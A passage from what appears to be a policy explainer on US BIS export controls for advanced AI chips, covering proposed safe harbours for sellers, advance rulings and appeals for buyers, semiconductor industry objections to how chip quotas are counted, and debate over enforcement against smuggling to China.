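A *safe harbour* is a promise not to penalise someone who has taken specified steps. BIS proposed one for exporters in its *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004). An exporter that found a red flag would investigate it, report the facts and its conclusion to BIS before shipping, and wait. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. If BIS agreed with the exporter's conclusion or chose not to respond, it wouldn't penalise the exporter over that red flag, provided the exporter had been honest.

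Few companies seem to have wanted this scheme. According to BIS's withdrawal notice (2006), commenters found it too complex and lengthy, and some thought a licence application would be simpler and probably faster. Exporters also couldn't apply for a licence while BIS was considering their reports. A safe harbour for chip buyers would have to be quicker than the licence application it replaces.

Under a stop-sale system, BIS could promise not to penalise a seller for selling to a buyer with a hidden owner if the seller had no reason to suspect one, entered the buyer's details truthfully and received the system's approval. This would protect the distributor whose sale took the five firms over the limit, and would give sellers a reason to use the system.

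Buyers would benefit more from an advance ruling. The Brazilian universities could ask BIS once whether they count separately and show the answer to every seller. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, similarly asked for a definition of "headquartered" and a way for companies to confirm where their controlling headquarters are.

A company that discovers it has exceeded a limit by mistake can already report itself. BIS treats this as a reason to lower the penalty but doesn't promise to waive it. The report has to arrive before the government learns of the violation and starts an investigation. If BIS added up every seller's records each month, it might find honest mistakes before the buyers did, so it would be fair to give buyers a short period to explain.

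If BIS refuses a buyer a licence, the buyer can appeal to BIS. But if a chip maker or a stop-sale system blocks a sale because of a suspected link between the buyer and another company, there may be no official decision to appeal against. The buyer should at least learn which company it has been linked to and be able to give evidence to a person. Meanwhile, the seller could ship as many chips as would be lawful if the link were real. If the supposed group had already received 1,500 chips, a buyer wanting 600 could have 200 straight away.

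### What does the industry object to?

The Semiconductor Industry Association raised its objections in April 2025, weeks before LPP was due to apply. It didn't estimate the cost of compliance, but several of its complaints were about how BIS counted.

It considered the LPP limit already out of date because the TPP of some of its members' products had nearly quadrupled in two years. The allowance would cover only about 425 chips four times as powerful as the H100. Those would still provide as much computing power as 1,700 H100s, but be a smaller share of what an ordinary data centre used. Anthropic, by contrast, had wanted a lower limit in some countries.

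The association also showed that adding up transactions can count the same chips more than once. In its example of the national quotas, 0.9 million TPP of computing power was counted as 2.7 million because wafers and dies passed through several countries during manufacturing. Replacements for failed chips could also use up a quota. BIS could avoid both problems by counting only working chips delivered to their final user.

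The association also objected that LPP excluded sales through distributors even when the manufacturer knew who would use the chips. It argued that the manufacturer usually has to know, because it helps plan the data centre's power and networking. It acknowledged that BIS wanted to stop sellers losing track of who uses the chips. The smuggling cases partly support BIS's concern, since buyers repeatedly deceived sellers about the user. An exception for distributor sales would be reasonable if the manufacturer named the user and checked the delivery.

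Objections to the November 2026 rule are still developing. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't published the evidence against each of the five countries or shown that more licensing would work better than enforcing existing rules. SemiAnalysis's tally of delayed and cancelled business gives a sense of the stakes, but it doesn't measure what counting purchases or checking owners would cost.

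Supporters of stricter enforcement reply that the current system isn't stopping enough chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would be about a million H100s at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server and cooling, or fewer chips if many were newer models. Greg Thomas, whose company monitors the grey market in chips, told Gerut that "the money is just too good" for smugglers and that the industry's approach to compliance hasn't kept up.

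The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wants to combine BIS with the Treasury's sanctions office and other agencies to share intelligence and enforce the rules in real time. That could help detect split orders if it let the people who count chip orders see what the Treasury knows about who is paying for them.
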